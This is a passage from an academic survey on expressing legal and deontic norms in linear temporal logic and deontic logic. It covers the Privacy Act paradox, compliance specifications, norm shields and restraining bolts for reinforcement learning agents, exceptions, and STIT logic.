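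| N2 | C → FA | With an order, the firm may collect personal information | With an order, the firm does collect it at some point |
| N3 | G¬A → G¬D | If the firm may not collect personal information, it may not collect medical information | If the firm never collects personal information, it never collects medical information |
| N4 | FA → FD | If the firm may collect personal information, it may collect medical information | If the firm collects personal information at some point, it also collects medical information at some point |

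The firm's conduct gives the following trace.

| Moment | Facts that hold |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | A, D |
| 2 | B |
| 3 and after | none |

All four formulas are true of this trace. N1 is true because the firm destroys the personal information at moment 2, and N2 because it never has a court order. N3 is true because its condition, that the firm never collects personal information, is false. N4 is true because the firm collects both kinds. The formulas are also true at every later moment, so a program that checked them would report that the firm complied with the Act.

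N3 fails to rule out the violation. Its condition should be that the firm is prohibited from collecting personal information, which is true at moment 1, but the formula's condition is that the firm never collects any. The firm makes this condition false by breaking the first prohibition, so the second does not apply.

N3 and N4 together also make FA and FD equivalent. Governatori mentions this in a note and calls it harmless for his purposes, but it produces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a firm illegally collects personal information, destroys it unread and never collects medical information. Section 2 excuses the firm's only violation, but the firm's trace makes N4 false. The firm would have to collect medical information too to satisfy the formulas, and that would be a second offence.

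Governatori presented the Act and the scenario to about a dozen legal professionals, from corporate counsel to law professors and high court judges. All of them agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. He called this a "pseudo empirical validation" because a proper one would need a ruling from a court or another body with the power to interpret an Act of the same structure. The lawyers' answers support his reading of the Act, which his critics share, but they don't bear on whether a different set of LTL formulas would give the right verdict. He acknowledged that the example refutes one formalisation and not LTL itself.

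Governatori's diagnosis also applies beyond temporal logic. After a compensated violation, the situation is still legal, though less than ideal. If a logic defines an act as permitted whenever it occurs in at least one legal state, the compensated violation is permitted, and so is anything whose permission depends on it. He says that standard deontic logic has the same paradox, and he conjectured that every logic that defines permission this way has some version of it.

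### The Act as a business process

*No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) raises the same objection to software that checks business processes. The details are in Hashmi's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Business Process Compliance Management Frameworks* (2015), which Governatori supervised. It applies the Privacy Act to COMPAS, the compliance framework for which Elgammal and colleagues made their comparison. Users of COMPAS choose ready-made patterns such as "A isAbsent", which the software converts into LTL.

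COMPAS has no pattern for permissions. This looks reasonable, since nobody can violate a permission. However, Hashmi points out that permissions determine which prohibitions are in force. A firm that obtains a court order and then collects both kinds of information complies with the Act, but a program that knows only the prohibition on medical information would reject its conduct. He therefore added permission as the negation of prohibition, and arrived at two formulas:

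G(C ∨ G¬A ∨ F(A ∧ FB))

G(FA ∨ G¬D)

Both formulas hold in a process where a firm without an order collects personal information, collects medical information and then destroys the personal information. The second formula restates N3 and requires it to hold at every moment. Dropping N2 and N4 removes the strange requirement that firms use their permissions, but the formulas still allow the illegal collection. The example is stronger than the original because the paradox no longer depends on the least plausible of the four formulas.

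The second formula also forbids something that the Act allows. A firm with a court order may collect medical information without collecting personal information, because section 3 requires only that the firm have permission to collect personal information. On that trace FA is false and D happens, so the formula is false. Both errors occur because the formula replaces the Act's condition, that the firm has permission to collect personal information, with the condition that the firm collects that information.

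Hashmi compared seven compliance frameworks and found that only two could represent permissions, and neither uses temporal logic. One of the two, Process Compliance Language, was the only framework to support every kind of norm in his classification. Governatori co-developed it, so this result deserves some caution. Temporal logic's gap in representing permissions is better supported, because Elgammal and colleagues had reported it too, despite favouring temporal logic.

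### Sorting traces into three groups

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, accepted the legal verdict on the Privacy Act but rejected the translation. They replied that "permitted" and "will eventually happen" have entirely different meanings, so formulas that confuse them unsurprisingly give absurd results. Their own formulas describe what a whole trace must be like for the firm to have complied, rather than translating the Act section by section.

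| Kind of trace | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) |
| Violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))) |

A trace is fully compliant if the firm has a court order whenever it collects anything. A trace is weakly compliant if the firm collects personal information without an order at least once, but each time destroys the information then or later, and never collects medical information without an order. All other traces are violating.

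Alechina and colleagues state that every trace satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. To check this, start with the traces that are not violating. The negation of the third formula is

G(¬C → ¬D) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB),

which consists of the last two parts of the formula for weak compliance. A trace that satisfies it is weakly compliant if the firm ever collects personal information without an order, since the remaining part, F(¬C ∧ A), is then true as well. If the firm never does so, then at every moment it either has an order or collects nothing, and the trace is fully compliant. So every trace belongs to at least one group.

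No trace belongs to more than one group. A fully compliant trace has no moment at which C is false and A or D is true, while every trace in the other two groups has one. A weakly compliant trace satisfies the negation of the third formula, so it cannot be violating. Governatori's trace is violating, as it should be, because at moment 1 the firm collects medical information without an order.

The formulas simplify the Act in ways that Alechina and colleagues partly acknowledge. Section 2 requires the firm to destroy the information before accessing it. They suggest that ¬read U destroyed, "nobody reads the information until someone destroys it", would capture this better than B. They also note that a real law would set a time limit. Without one, a firm could put off the destruction forever, and nobody could name the moment at which it broke the law. The formulas also allow one later occurrence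 of B to make FB true for every earlier collection, so B has to mean that the firm destroys everything it has illegally collected so far.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018) repeated the reply two years later in a survey in the journal issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, and used it to argue more generally that the main classes of norms in multi-agent systems research can all be treated as conditions on traces. They argued that a suitable temporal logic can describe either the traces that obey a norm or those that violate it.

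### Who does the legal reasoning

Section 3 of the Act refers to permission to collect personal information, but the three formulas refer only to the court order. Before writing them, someone had to work out that only a court order gives this permission, and that destroying the information is an excuse and does not give permission.

Governatori anticipated this kind of reply. He granted that one could list every trace that does not breach the norms and write formulas to fit the list, but he called such *ex post* analysis useless, for two reasons. People would first have to work out for themselves which norms apply at which moments and which traces violate them. If the specification comes from the system under test, the system will always pass, so the test is uninformative.

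The second reason does not apply to the formulas of Alechina and colleagues, because those formulas come from the Act, not from any firm's conduct, and Governatori's own trace fails the test.

The first reason is stronger. Suppose parliament amends the Act so that a person's consent also gives permission to collect her personal information. In a deontic logic with rules for permissions, a lawyer adds one rule, and the effect on medical information follows automatically from section 3. With formulas about traces, someone has to notice that the amendment also affects section 3, and then replace C with C ∨ consent throughout. This is easy for an Act with three sections, but Hashmi cites a real business process with about 40 tasks. An expert would have to consider over 100 obligations and fill them in by hand for more than 25,000 states.

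Neufeld and colleagues later showed that, for some sets of norms, a program can do this work instead by reasoning in a deontic logic and outputting temporal formulas. This removes most of the labour, but the reasoning about permissions still takes place outside temporal logic, which supports part of Governatori's point. Governatori maintained his position in a later keynote abstract, arguing that temporal logic either fails to capture some aspects of normative reasoning or "produces outcomes conflicting with the expected legal outcomes".

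### A proof of impossibility

Neufeld and colleagues distinguished two possible meanings of "representing a norm" in LTL. An explicit representation, which Governatori had criticized, is an LTL operator that behaves as an obligation does in deontic logic. An implicit representation, which Alechina and colleagues had defended, is a compliance specification.

To show that no explicit representation exists, Neufeld and colleagues suppose that there is one. Call it Obl(p, q). It has to meet two requirements: it must directly represent the statement "p is obligatory when q", and it must be true of exactly the traces that comply with O(p|q). They also assume that at least one trace complies with at least one obligation, which nobody would dispute. The proof is short:

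1. Take a trace that complies with O(p|q). By the second requirement, Obl(p, q) is true of it.
2. Since Obl(p, q) represents "p is obligatory when q", its negation represents "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission to omit p.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, so the trace complies with this one.
4. Therefore ¬Obl(p, q) is also true of the trace, which contradicts step 1.

The proof fails at step 4 without a premise that the two requirements do not include. The second requirement equates truth with compliance only for obligations, and step 4 needs the same equation for permissions. The compliance specification of a punctual obligation, G(q → p), meets the second requirement. Its negation, F(q ∧ ¬p), is the violation specification, which differs from a permission to omit p. G(q → p) fails as an explicit representation only because the negation of an explicit representation has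 to express a permission.

With the extra premise, the result follows almost immediately. Every trace complies with a permission, so ¬Obl(p, q) must be true of every trace, which means Obl(p, q) is true of none. But Obl(p, q) must be true of every trace that complies with the obligation, and at least one trace does.

This argument applies to LTL and to any other language in which each sentence is either true or false of a trace and negation reverses the two, so a more expressive temporal logic of the same type would not help. Deontic logic avoids the problem because it does not equate truth with compliance. Neufeld and colleagues point out that an obligation and the corresponding permission to ignore it cannot both be true, but a single trace can comply with each separately. They therefore gave up the first requirement and kept the second, which leaves them with compliance specifications.

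If the labels record only ordinary facts, no LTL formula can be true exactly when the obligation is in force, whether or not anyone complies. The theorem does not rule out such a formula, because looking for one means giving up the second requirement, but a simpler argument does. One country might forbid merchants to enter dangerous places while another does not. The merchant's original day, with the attack at moment 2, could take place in either country with the same facts at every moment. An LTL formula has the same truth value on identical traces, so it cannot be true in the country with the ban and false in the other.

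An engineer could add the missing fact as a label, such as entry_banned. LTL can then describe when the ban is in force and when someone breaks it, but it treats the label like any other fact. For example, entry_banned and entry_required can both be true at the same time unless the engineer adds a formula to rule that out.

An older proposal, which the 2018 survey by Alechina and colleagues traces to Anderson and Kanger, adds a single fact, viol, meaning "a violation has occurred". It defines "p is obligatory" as "¬p necessarily implies viol". Translating "necessarily" as "always" gives G(¬p → viol). Unlike G p, this formula can remain true after a violation. But it is also true of every trace on which p happens to hold throughout, so a merchant who wore a hat every day of her life would be obliged to wear one. "Always" is too weak here because an LTL formula concerns only what happens on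 a single trace, whereas "necessarily" has to cover what could have happened.

### Stating an obligation and describing compliance

The formula G(q → p) has several properties that would be serious faults in a statement of obligation but are harmless in a description of compliance. For example, G(q → p) and G(q → ¬p) are both true if q never happens. Suppose q stands for a merchant being attacked by bandits and p for her negotiating. If the formulas stated obligations, a merchant who never meets a bandit would be required both to negotiate if attacked and not to. But they are correct as descriptions, because her day complies with either norm. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) rejects the ordinary "if … then" for writing conditional norms and makes conditional obligations a basic part of its language.

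Different norms can also have the same compliance specification. "If you are driving, wear a seat belt" gives G(driving → belt), and "if you are not wearing a seat belt, do not drive" gives G(¬belt → ¬driving), which is logically equivalent. But if someone is already driving without a belt, the first norm requires her to put it on, and the second requires her to stop. This difference does not affect a shield, because the same traces violate both norms, but it matters to a lawyer who has to explain what the driver should have done.

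Governatori's example therefore shows that reading "obligatory" as "always" and "permitted" as "eventually" leads to wrong legal verdicts. The theorem supports the broader claim that no other operator can make truth coincide with compliance for both obligations and permissions. Neither result counts against the formulas of Alechina and colleagues, which identify the traces that comply with the Privacy Act, including those that rely on the defence in section 2. But those formulas do not show that LTL can derive one permission from another, which section 3 of the Act requires.

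*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) offers a similar solution in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. It responds to the old worry about whether norms can be true or false by treating them as constraints on possible worlds. A compliance specification likewise constrains traces, so an engineer cannot obtain a permission by negating the specification. For example, the negation of G ¬at_danger is F at_danger, which describes the days on which the merchant enters a dangerous place but does not permit her to enter one.

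## Permissions, exceptions and rules about what counts as what

If an engineer writes the forest authority's ban on felling in LTL as G ¬felling, she cannot then allow each household one tree by adding a formula. A trace must satisfy every formula in a specification, so a new formula either rules out more traces or changes nothing. A trace in which a household fells its one tree violates G ¬felling, whatever formulas are added.

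A logic is monotonic if new premises never take away a conclusion that followed from the old ones. LTL is monotonic, but legal reasoning is not. A lawyer who knows only about the ban concludes that a household must leave its trees standing. When she learns of the allowance, she withdraws that conclusion without concluding that the ban was never in force. Her reasoning is defeasible, meaning that further information can defeat it. As *Know your exceptions* (2024) explains, an exception contradicts a defeasible generalisation without falsifying it, whereas a single counterexample refutes a universal one, such as G ¬felling.

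### Writing exceptions into the condition

The usual remedy is to rewrite the norm so that it never applies to the exceptional cases. An obligation O(p) and a strong permission of ¬p when q holds become the single obligation O(p|¬q), whose compliance specification is G(¬q → p). In the forest example, the specification is G(¬first_tree → ¬felling). Alechina and colleagues handled the court order in the Privacy Act the same way. Neufeld and colleagues describe the method as "tedious, but not impossible".

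Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. If the authority suspends the allowance in the nesting season, but not for diseased trees, the formula becomes

G((¬first_tree ∨ (nesting ∧ ¬diseased)) → ¬felling).

The three facts in the condition can combine in eight ways, and the ban applies in five of them. Under the formula, a household's second tree stays protected even if it is diseased, because disease lifts only the seasonal restriction.

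For a single norm, a condition like this grows slowly because it includes each exception once, but it grows faster when norms share exceptions or when one permission depends on another. If ten bans share the allowance and its two qualifications, a rulebook contains the ten bans and three more rules, while the formulas repeat the three facts for each ban. If ten permissions form a chain, each depending on the one before and adding one fact of its own, the ten conditions include a total of 55 facts (1 + 2 + … + 10). Any change to the first permission then changes all ten conditions.

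An engineer can avoid the repetition by defining a label such as may_fell once, with a formula of the form G(may_fell ↔ …). But because the formula says "if and only if", it must list every ground for permission. When the authority recognises a new ground, the engineer has to rewrite the definition, because she cannot add to it in a monotonic logic.

Norms with deadlines raise a further question, which is where in the formula the exception belongs. Suppose a flood excuses the merchant from reaching the market before sunset. Adding the exception to the trigger gives

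G((at_home ∧ ¬flood) → (at_market R ¬sundown)),

which excuses her only if the flood is under way while she is at home. If it starts after she leaves, she still violates the norm at sunset. To cover that case, the flood has to end the duty:

G(at_home → ((at_market ∨ flood) R ¬sundown)).

This version excuses her even if the water falls again at once and she has plenty of time left. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) separates these cases by letting some exceptions prevent a norm's activation and others prevent the fulfilment or violation of a specific obligation. The framework keeps exceptions separate from the norms, so a drafter can add one without changing the original norm. Exceptions can also have exceptions themselves.

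### What a set of compliant traces leaves out

Nobody can violate a permission, so it can only readmit traces that some ban had excluded. If the forest authority expressly permits whistling and no rule has banned it, the permission does not change the set of compliant traces.

In their 2024 paper, Neufeld and colleagues accept this and treat permissions only as exceptions. They point out that the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mimamsa also recognises only this kind. An agent that only has to avoid violating a fixed set of norms needs no other kind, because it may already do anything that no norm forbids.

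The loss appears when the norms change, for example if the authority later bans all noise in the forest. An express permission to whistle might survive as an exception to the new ban, but the mere absence of a prohibition on whistling would not. The old specification is the same in both cases, so an engineer who has only that specification cannot tell whether to exempt whistling.

A temporal formula also doesn't record the reason for an exception. G(¬first_tree → ¬felling) exempts a household's first tree, but the formula would be the same whether the authority had granted an allowance or had never extended the ban to first trees. *Know your exceptions* notes a similar gap in its own general definition of an exception, which separates exceptions from the cases that a generalisation covers but doesn't specify what justifies the separation. Logics for defeasible reasoning each give an account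 of that justification.

### Rules about what counts as what

Much of a legal code consists of rules that neither require nor forbid anything, including constitutive norms, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Neufeld gives the example "driving at 65 kph counts as speeding". Neufeld follows the philosopher John Searle in distinguishing brute facts, such as a car's speed, from institutional facts, such as speeding, which exist only because of people's rules.

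Whether someone has broken a norm can depend entirely on such a rule. In another of Neufeld's examples, a hospital prohibits violations of patient privacy, and someone opens file X. The prohibition applies to this act only if, under a further rule, opening file X counts as violating patient privacy.

Constitutive norms also connect permissions with the bans they qualify. Neufeld describes a traffic code that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. The permission is an exception to the ban only because turning right counts as proceeding. A further rule could say that moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe. If going straight on and turning left also count as proceeding, and nothing else makes a turn unsafe, the code reduces to

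G(red_light → (¬straight ∧ ¬left ∧ (right → ¬object_within_1m))).

A shield could use this formula because a car's sensors can supply every fact in it. But the formula no longer contains the words "proceed" and "safe", so it is as awkward to amend as the formulas for the Privacy Act.

### Deriving the formula from the rules

In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues published an algorithm that automates this work. It takes a set of norms written in defeasible deontic logic, a rule language for obligations and permissions. The language has strict rules, whose conclusions always follow; defeasible rules, whose conclusions follow unless there is contrary evidence; and defeaters, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. When two rules conflict, a priority between them can decide which prevails. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives the conclusions.

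The algorithm considers every possible set of labels:

1. Take one set and assume that its labels are true and all other labels are false.
2. Ask the prover what is obligatory under those facts.
3. For each obligation, ask whether the prover can also show that it is met. If it cannot do so for even one, mark the set as bad.
4. When no sets remain, output a formula that forbids every bad set at every moment.

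Neufeld illustrates this with a rule for saving electricity in an empty room and a constitutive norm that counts having the lights off as saving electricity. The two labels, "empty" and "on", give four cases.

| True labels | Obligatory | Does the prover find that electricity is saved? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | yes | acceptable |
| empty | save electricity | yes | acceptable |
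| on | nothing | no | acceptable |
| empty, on | save electricity | no | bad |

The result is G ¬(on ∧ empty). This formula contains only facts that a sensor can detect, because the prover has already applied the rules about what counts as saving electricity. The prover also handles exceptions. If a permission defeats an obligation in some case, the prover does not report the obligation there, and the case is not classed as bad. The prover therefore does the defeasible reasoning, and the LTL formula only encodes the outcome.

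Neufeld and colleagues prove that the output is a compliance specification for the whole set of norms. The theorem requires that the norms mention only labels, or concepts that constitutive norms define from labels. It also covers only punctual obligations, so it does not apply to the market deadline.

The published formula needs a small correction because it describes each bad set only by the labels that are true. For example, if merchants may enter dangerous places only with an escort, the set {at_danger} is bad and {at_danger, escort} is not. The published formula turns the bad set into G ¬at_danger, which forbids even escorted merchants to enter. Including the absent labels gives the correct formula, G ¬(at_danger ∧ ¬escort), and the theorem then holds. The error does not affect the wood-collecting experiments, because the exception there depends on the absence of a label (the merchant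 has no wood yet), so extra labels never make a bad case acceptable.

The number of cases to check grows exponentially, because n labels have 2ⁿ possible sets. Twenty labels require 1,048,576 cases. The 2022 version of the Merchant game has 29 labels, which would require about 537 million cases, most of them impossible in the game. Neufeld's thesis reduces the number by ignoring labels that do not appear in the norms. Only two labels, at_wood and has_wood, appear in the first set of wood-collecting norms, which leaves four cases to check for each action.

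This shortcut does not help when the norms themselves mention many facts. A ban with ten exceptions, each with one exception of its own, uses 21 labels. The algorithm would go through about 2.1 million cases and forbid 59,049 of them one by one, although a person could write a single formula that names each label once. The algorithm needs to run only once before training, but must run again whenever the norms change.

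### The environmentally friendly merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested the algorithm with a set of norms for the Merchant game that combines constitutive norms with a permission:

- The merchant must be environmentally friendly.
- She counts as environmentally friendly unless something shows otherwise.
- Deforestation counts as not being environmentally friendly.
- Picking up wood counts as deforestation.
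- She may pick up wood if she has none.

The norms mention an action, pickup, which the labels do not record. The algorithm therefore describes it by the change it causes, from a cell with wood to a cell where the merchant has just collected something. It produces

G((at_wood ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_wood ∧ X at_collected)),

which means that a merchant who already has wood must not pick up more. On the most profitable route that satisfies the formula, she arrives at the market with one piece of wood. She still cuts down other trees on the way and leaves the wood behind, because the game pays a small reward for cutting and these norms count only picking up as deforestation.

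A second version closes this gap with two more rules. Cutting wood from a tree also counts as deforestation, and if the merchant may pick up wood, she may also cut it. The second rule derives one permission from another, which is the structure that made Governatori's translation of the Privacy Act fail. It causes no problem here because the prover derives the permission before any temporal formula exists. The algorithm adds a formula that forbids cutting wood while the merchant has wood, and on the resulting route she takes wood from only one tree.

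In both versions, the route matched the one the normative supervisor produced from the same norms. This supports the translation, but it does not show that an agent can learn under it. The shielding software was still under development, so Neufeld and colleagues picked the best compliant routes by hand.

The second version still has a loophole. The ban on cutting depends on whether the merchant has wood, and she has none until she picks some up, so she could cut down every tree in the forest, leave the wood lying, and pick up only the last piece. This satisfies the formulas because the norms themselves permit it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies the related problem of norm avoidance, in which an agent deliberately brings about an exception to escape a norm. The merchant would only have to keep the exception in force by not picking up wood, and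 the reward for cutting gives her a reason to do so.

A correct translation can also hide why the norms exist. Neufeld observes that neither formula mentions deforestation or the duty to be environmentally friendly. Someone who reads that a merchant with wood must not pick up more could mistake this for a limit on how much she can carry. Neufeld grants that the formulas can clarify what behaviour a set of norms leads to, but argues that holding an agent to account also requires the norms behind them.

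### Cancelling a penalty

Neufeld and colleagues (2024) handle the same permission without a theorem prover. They use a normative restraining bolt, a set of violation specifications that each carry a penalty for the learning agent. The ban on cutting wood has the violation specification F(at_tree ∧ extract) and a penalty of 100. For the permission, they add an "exception specification", F(extract ∧ at_tree ∧ ¬has_wood), with a reward of 100.

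| What the merchant does | From the ban | From the exception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts wood when she has none | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Cuts wood when she already has some | −100 | 0 | −100 |

The trained merchant cut wood exactly once. In this version of the game, cutting also collects the wood, so she cannot keep cutting down trees while having no wood. She could drop her wood to regain the permission, but the game penalises unloading anywhere except at the market.

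Together, the two formulas have the same effect on her total reward as a single penalty of 100 for cutting wood when she already has some. In this example, the result is the same as writing the exception into the ban's condition, but the engineer can leave the ban as it is. Because an added reward can cancel a penalty, rewards and penalties provide a form of defeasibility that LTL lacks, since adding a formula to an LTL specification can never lift a restriction.

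Neufeld and colleagues accurately say that the device can "simulate" permissions. If the authority repealed the ban and the engineer removed only the penalty, a real permission would become redundant, but the exception specification would give the merchant a reward of 100 each time she cut wood when she had none, which would create an incentive to cut it.

Overlapping exceptions cause the same problem. Suppose the authority also permits the merchant to cut diseased trees. If she has no wood and comes to a diseased tree, both exceptions apply, and she receives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for cutting it. Two permissions should have the same effect as one, leaving her free to cut the tree without rewarding her for it. The engineer can correct the total by adding a penalty of 100 when both exceptions apply. With three overlapping exceptions, the engineer may need seven exception and correction formulas,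 and with k of them, up to 2ᵏ − 1. The engineer could instead rewrite the exceptions so that they never overlap, but would then again have to edit existing rules whenever a new exception was added.

The reward also has to arrive at the same time as the penalty. It does in the wood-collecting case, because one action triggers both. In the flood case, the reward might arrive three steps before the penalty at sunset. If the discount factor is 0.9, the penalty of 100 is discounted to 100 · 0.9³ = 72.9 at the time of the flood. A late merchant then gains 27.1, and one who arrives on time despite the flood keeps the full reward of 100. The published exception specifications avoid this problem because they apply only to punctual obligations.

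The permission to cut wood is also just a number attached to a formula, and no other permission can follow from it. If a permission to sell wood depended on the permission to cut it, the engineer would have to work out when selling was permitted and add another reward by hand.

The 2025 paper by Neufeld and colleagues and *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) both still define exception specifications, but their formal definition of the bolt allows only penalties, which excludes the cancelling reward. The 2026 paper also explicitly leaves out constitutive norms. In the 2024 experiment, the ban is on cutting wood from a tree and doesn't mention deforestation, so the engineer has to decide what counts as deforestation before she writes the first formula.

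## Norms that name an action

A ban on cutting wood names an action, but a state's labels record only what is true in that state. Neufeld and colleagues use two traffic rules to show how this causes errors in their first algorithm, which searches for sets of labels that violate the norms.

Under O(stop|red_light), the prover derives an obligation to stop in any state labelled red_light. No label records stopping, so the prover cannot show that the driver meets the obligation, and the algorithm marks the state as bad. The resulting formula, G ¬red_light, forbids her to be at a red light, even if she is about to stop. The algorithm also fails to enforce the rule against drinking while driving, O(¬drink|driving). No label records drinking, so the algorithm accepts a state labelled "driving", and she can then drink without making any formula false.

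### Coding an action as a change

Neufeld and colleagues' second algorithm describes each action by a condition that holds before it and a condition that holds after it. For every set of labels and every action, the algorithm adds the action to the facts and asks the prover again what is obligatory. If the state was bad but the action meets every obligation, the algorithm takes the state off the list and records the action as mandatory there. If the state was acceptable but the action leaves an obligation unmet, it records the action as prohibited there. Writing Γ for the labels of the state, the formulas are

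mandatory: G(Γ → (before ∧ X after))

prohibited: G(Γ → ¬(before ∧ X after)).

Suppose an engineer represents drinking as a change from a full glass to an empty one. The ban on drinking while driving then becomes G(driving → ¬(full_glass ∧ X empty_glass)). This formula also forbids the driver from spilling the whole drink at once, and it allows her to finish the drink in two gulps, because the glass is partly full in between.

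Mandatory actions are also a problem, because the formula requires the condition before the action as well as the one after it. If merchants must negotiate in dangerous cells, and unloading goods counts as negotiating, the algorithm produces G(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty)). A merchant who enters a dangerous cell with nothing to unload violates this formula whatever she does. The published algorithm also records only the first suitable action it finds in a bad state, so if fighting and unloading would both meet an obligation, the formula requires whichever the algorithm tried first. Joining the suitable actions with "or" would correct this.

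Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for this algorithm like the one they proved for the first. An action may have no single description, or its description may also fit other actions. Their example is the ban on cutting wood when the merchant already has some. They code cutting as "at a tree, then at wood", which gives

G((at_tree ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_tree ∧ X at_wood)).

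If wood already lies in the next cell, walking there from the tree is also a change from at_tree to at_wood, so the formula forbids it. A longer description could use the game's labels for neighbouring cells to distinguish the two actions on many maps, but not on all. It would fail, for example, if the merchant stood at the second tree in a row of four cells containing, from west to east, a tree, a tree, wood and wood, with nothing to the north or south.

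| | Her cell | Cell to the west | Cell to the east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she acts | tree | tree | wood |
| After cutting the tree | wood | tree | wood |
| After walking east | wood | tree | wood |

The labels change in the same way whichever she does, so no description of the change can forbid the cutting and allow the walk.

### Recording the chosen action

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues solved this problem by adding the chosen action to the trace. When the agent takes action a in state s, the automaton reads L(s) ∪ {a}, the labels of s plus the name of the action. Walking to the next cell then cannot satisfy F(at_tree ∧ extract), the violation specification for cutting wood. The traffic rules become G(red_light → stop) and G(driving → ¬drink).

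Norms that name an action are easy to enforce because a violation is visible as soon as the agent chooses the action. A mask can remove the action without any prediction. Agent-C, the monitor for customer-service agents, also relies on violations being visible at that point.

The 2025 version by Neufeld and colleagues labels pairs of a state and an action, so an engineer can define a label "felling" and use it to write the norm. The 2026 version by Neufeld and colleagues returns to labels on states, although one of its norms requires Pac-Man to perform the action "stop" after eating a ghost. A state label can express that duty only if the state also stores the action that led to it.

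An action label records what the agent chose, whether or not the action succeeded. A driver who brakes on ice and slides through a red light satisfies G(red_light → stop). If the norm instead required the car to be stationary, she would violate it even though braking was the best she could do. Neither norm depends on what else she could have done.

### Bringing about a fire or watching one

STIT logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", includes the alternatives in its models. A model is a tree of moments, and a history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, the agent's available actions divide the histories passing through that moment into groups. Choosing an action settles which group the actual history belongs to, and chance and other agents settle the rest.

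The formula [α cstit: A] is true on a history if A holds on every history in the group that agent α chose. By this definition, agents see to everything that is inevitable. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) notes that they could even have an obligation to bring about a tautology. The deliberative version, [α dstit: A], also requires that A fails on some history through the same moment, which captures the idea that an agent does something only if she could have chosen not to. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) use this version in work on self-driving cars.

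Suppose the merchant camps in a dry forest under a stormy sky. Any campfire or lightning strike will burn the forest down.

| History | Merchant | Sky | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | lights a fire | lightning | burns |
| h2 | lights a fire | no lightning | burns |
| h3 | lights no fire | lightning | burns |
| h4 | lights no fire | no lightning | survives |

On h1, the merchant sees to it that the forest burns, because it burns on both histories where she lights a fire, and it survives on h4. On h3, she merely witnesses the forest burn, because her choice left h4 open.

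Now suppose lightning was certain, so only h1 and h3 were possible. On h1 the merchant lights the same fire and the forest burns as before, but [merchant dstit: forest burns] is false because she could not have saved the forest. The trace of h1 is the same in both cases, including the action labels, so no LTL formula can mean "the merchant sees to it that the forest burns". The labelled Markov decision process has the missing information because it contains the other branches.

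Someone may still want to blame a merchant who lights a fire in a forest that is about to burn anyway. A separate ban on lighting fires would justify that blame, and an action label is enough to express the ban.

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of responsibility for harm when agents act in turn. An agent is responsible for seeing to harm if her action removed the last possibility of a harmless outcome, and counterfactually responsible if she had a strategy that would have prevented the harm. A merchant who has three moves to go and three attempts left before sunset sees to it that she is late if she stops to cut wood. But if the merchant at the fork takes the long road and is late because one move fails, she is responsible in neither sense, although she chose the riskier road. Chance removed her last possibility of arriving in time, and she had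 no strategy that was certain to work, because the short road can fail too.

### Bad results of reasonable risks

Pigozzi and van der Torre retell another of Horty's examples. Two drivers meet on a one-lane road with no time to communicate. Each can swerve or continue, and they avoid a collision only if exactly one swerves. Suppose both continue and crash. Looking back, with the other driver's choice fixed, each driver ought to have swerved, but looking forward, neither choice was better. Horty concludes that a driver may regret continuing but does not deserve blame for it. The crash violates a temporal norm such as G ¬collision on either view, so the norm does not distinguish the two judgements.

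Horty writes the forward-looking obligation as ⊙[α cstit: A]. It holds when every optimal action available to α guarantees A, where an action is optimal if no other ranks above it. His ranking does not use probabilities, so it ranks neither road above the other at the merchant's fork, where either might make her late.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rank actions by expected value instead. Their obligations can contain probabilities, so the merchant's becomes

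⊗[merchant cstit: P≥0.9(true U≤4 at_market)],

which means that she ought to see to it that she reaches the market within four steps with probability at least 0.9. The obligation holds if the optimal action makes the part after the colon true. If only a timely arrival has value, the optimal action is to take the short road, which gives her a probability of 0.9477. With a threshold of 0.95 she would have no such obligation, because even her best action falls short of it.

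Whether the merchant complies now depends on which road she takes, not on when she arrives. She complies if she takes the short road and arrives late, but not if she takes the long road and arrives in time. Under the original norm about sunset, both verdicts are reversed. A legislator might want both norms, one to address the damage that lateness causes and the other to address carelessness.

Makarova and Abbas admit that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but point out that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of a system's components. They also give a learning algorithm that improves a policy's reward while keeping it within a given constraint. They prove that the algorithm reaches a local optimum, so a better compliant policy may exist.

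The probabilities may also come from the agent's own beliefs, as in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021). If the merchant's map wrongly shows the long road as the shorter one, her beliefs can make the long road the one she ought to take.

### What the agent could have done

*The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* describes agency as ability together with the right opportunity. A merchant who knows how to unload goods has the ability, but she lacks the opportunity when she has no goods. An engineer can handle this case in LTL by making the duty to unload apply only when the merchant has goods.

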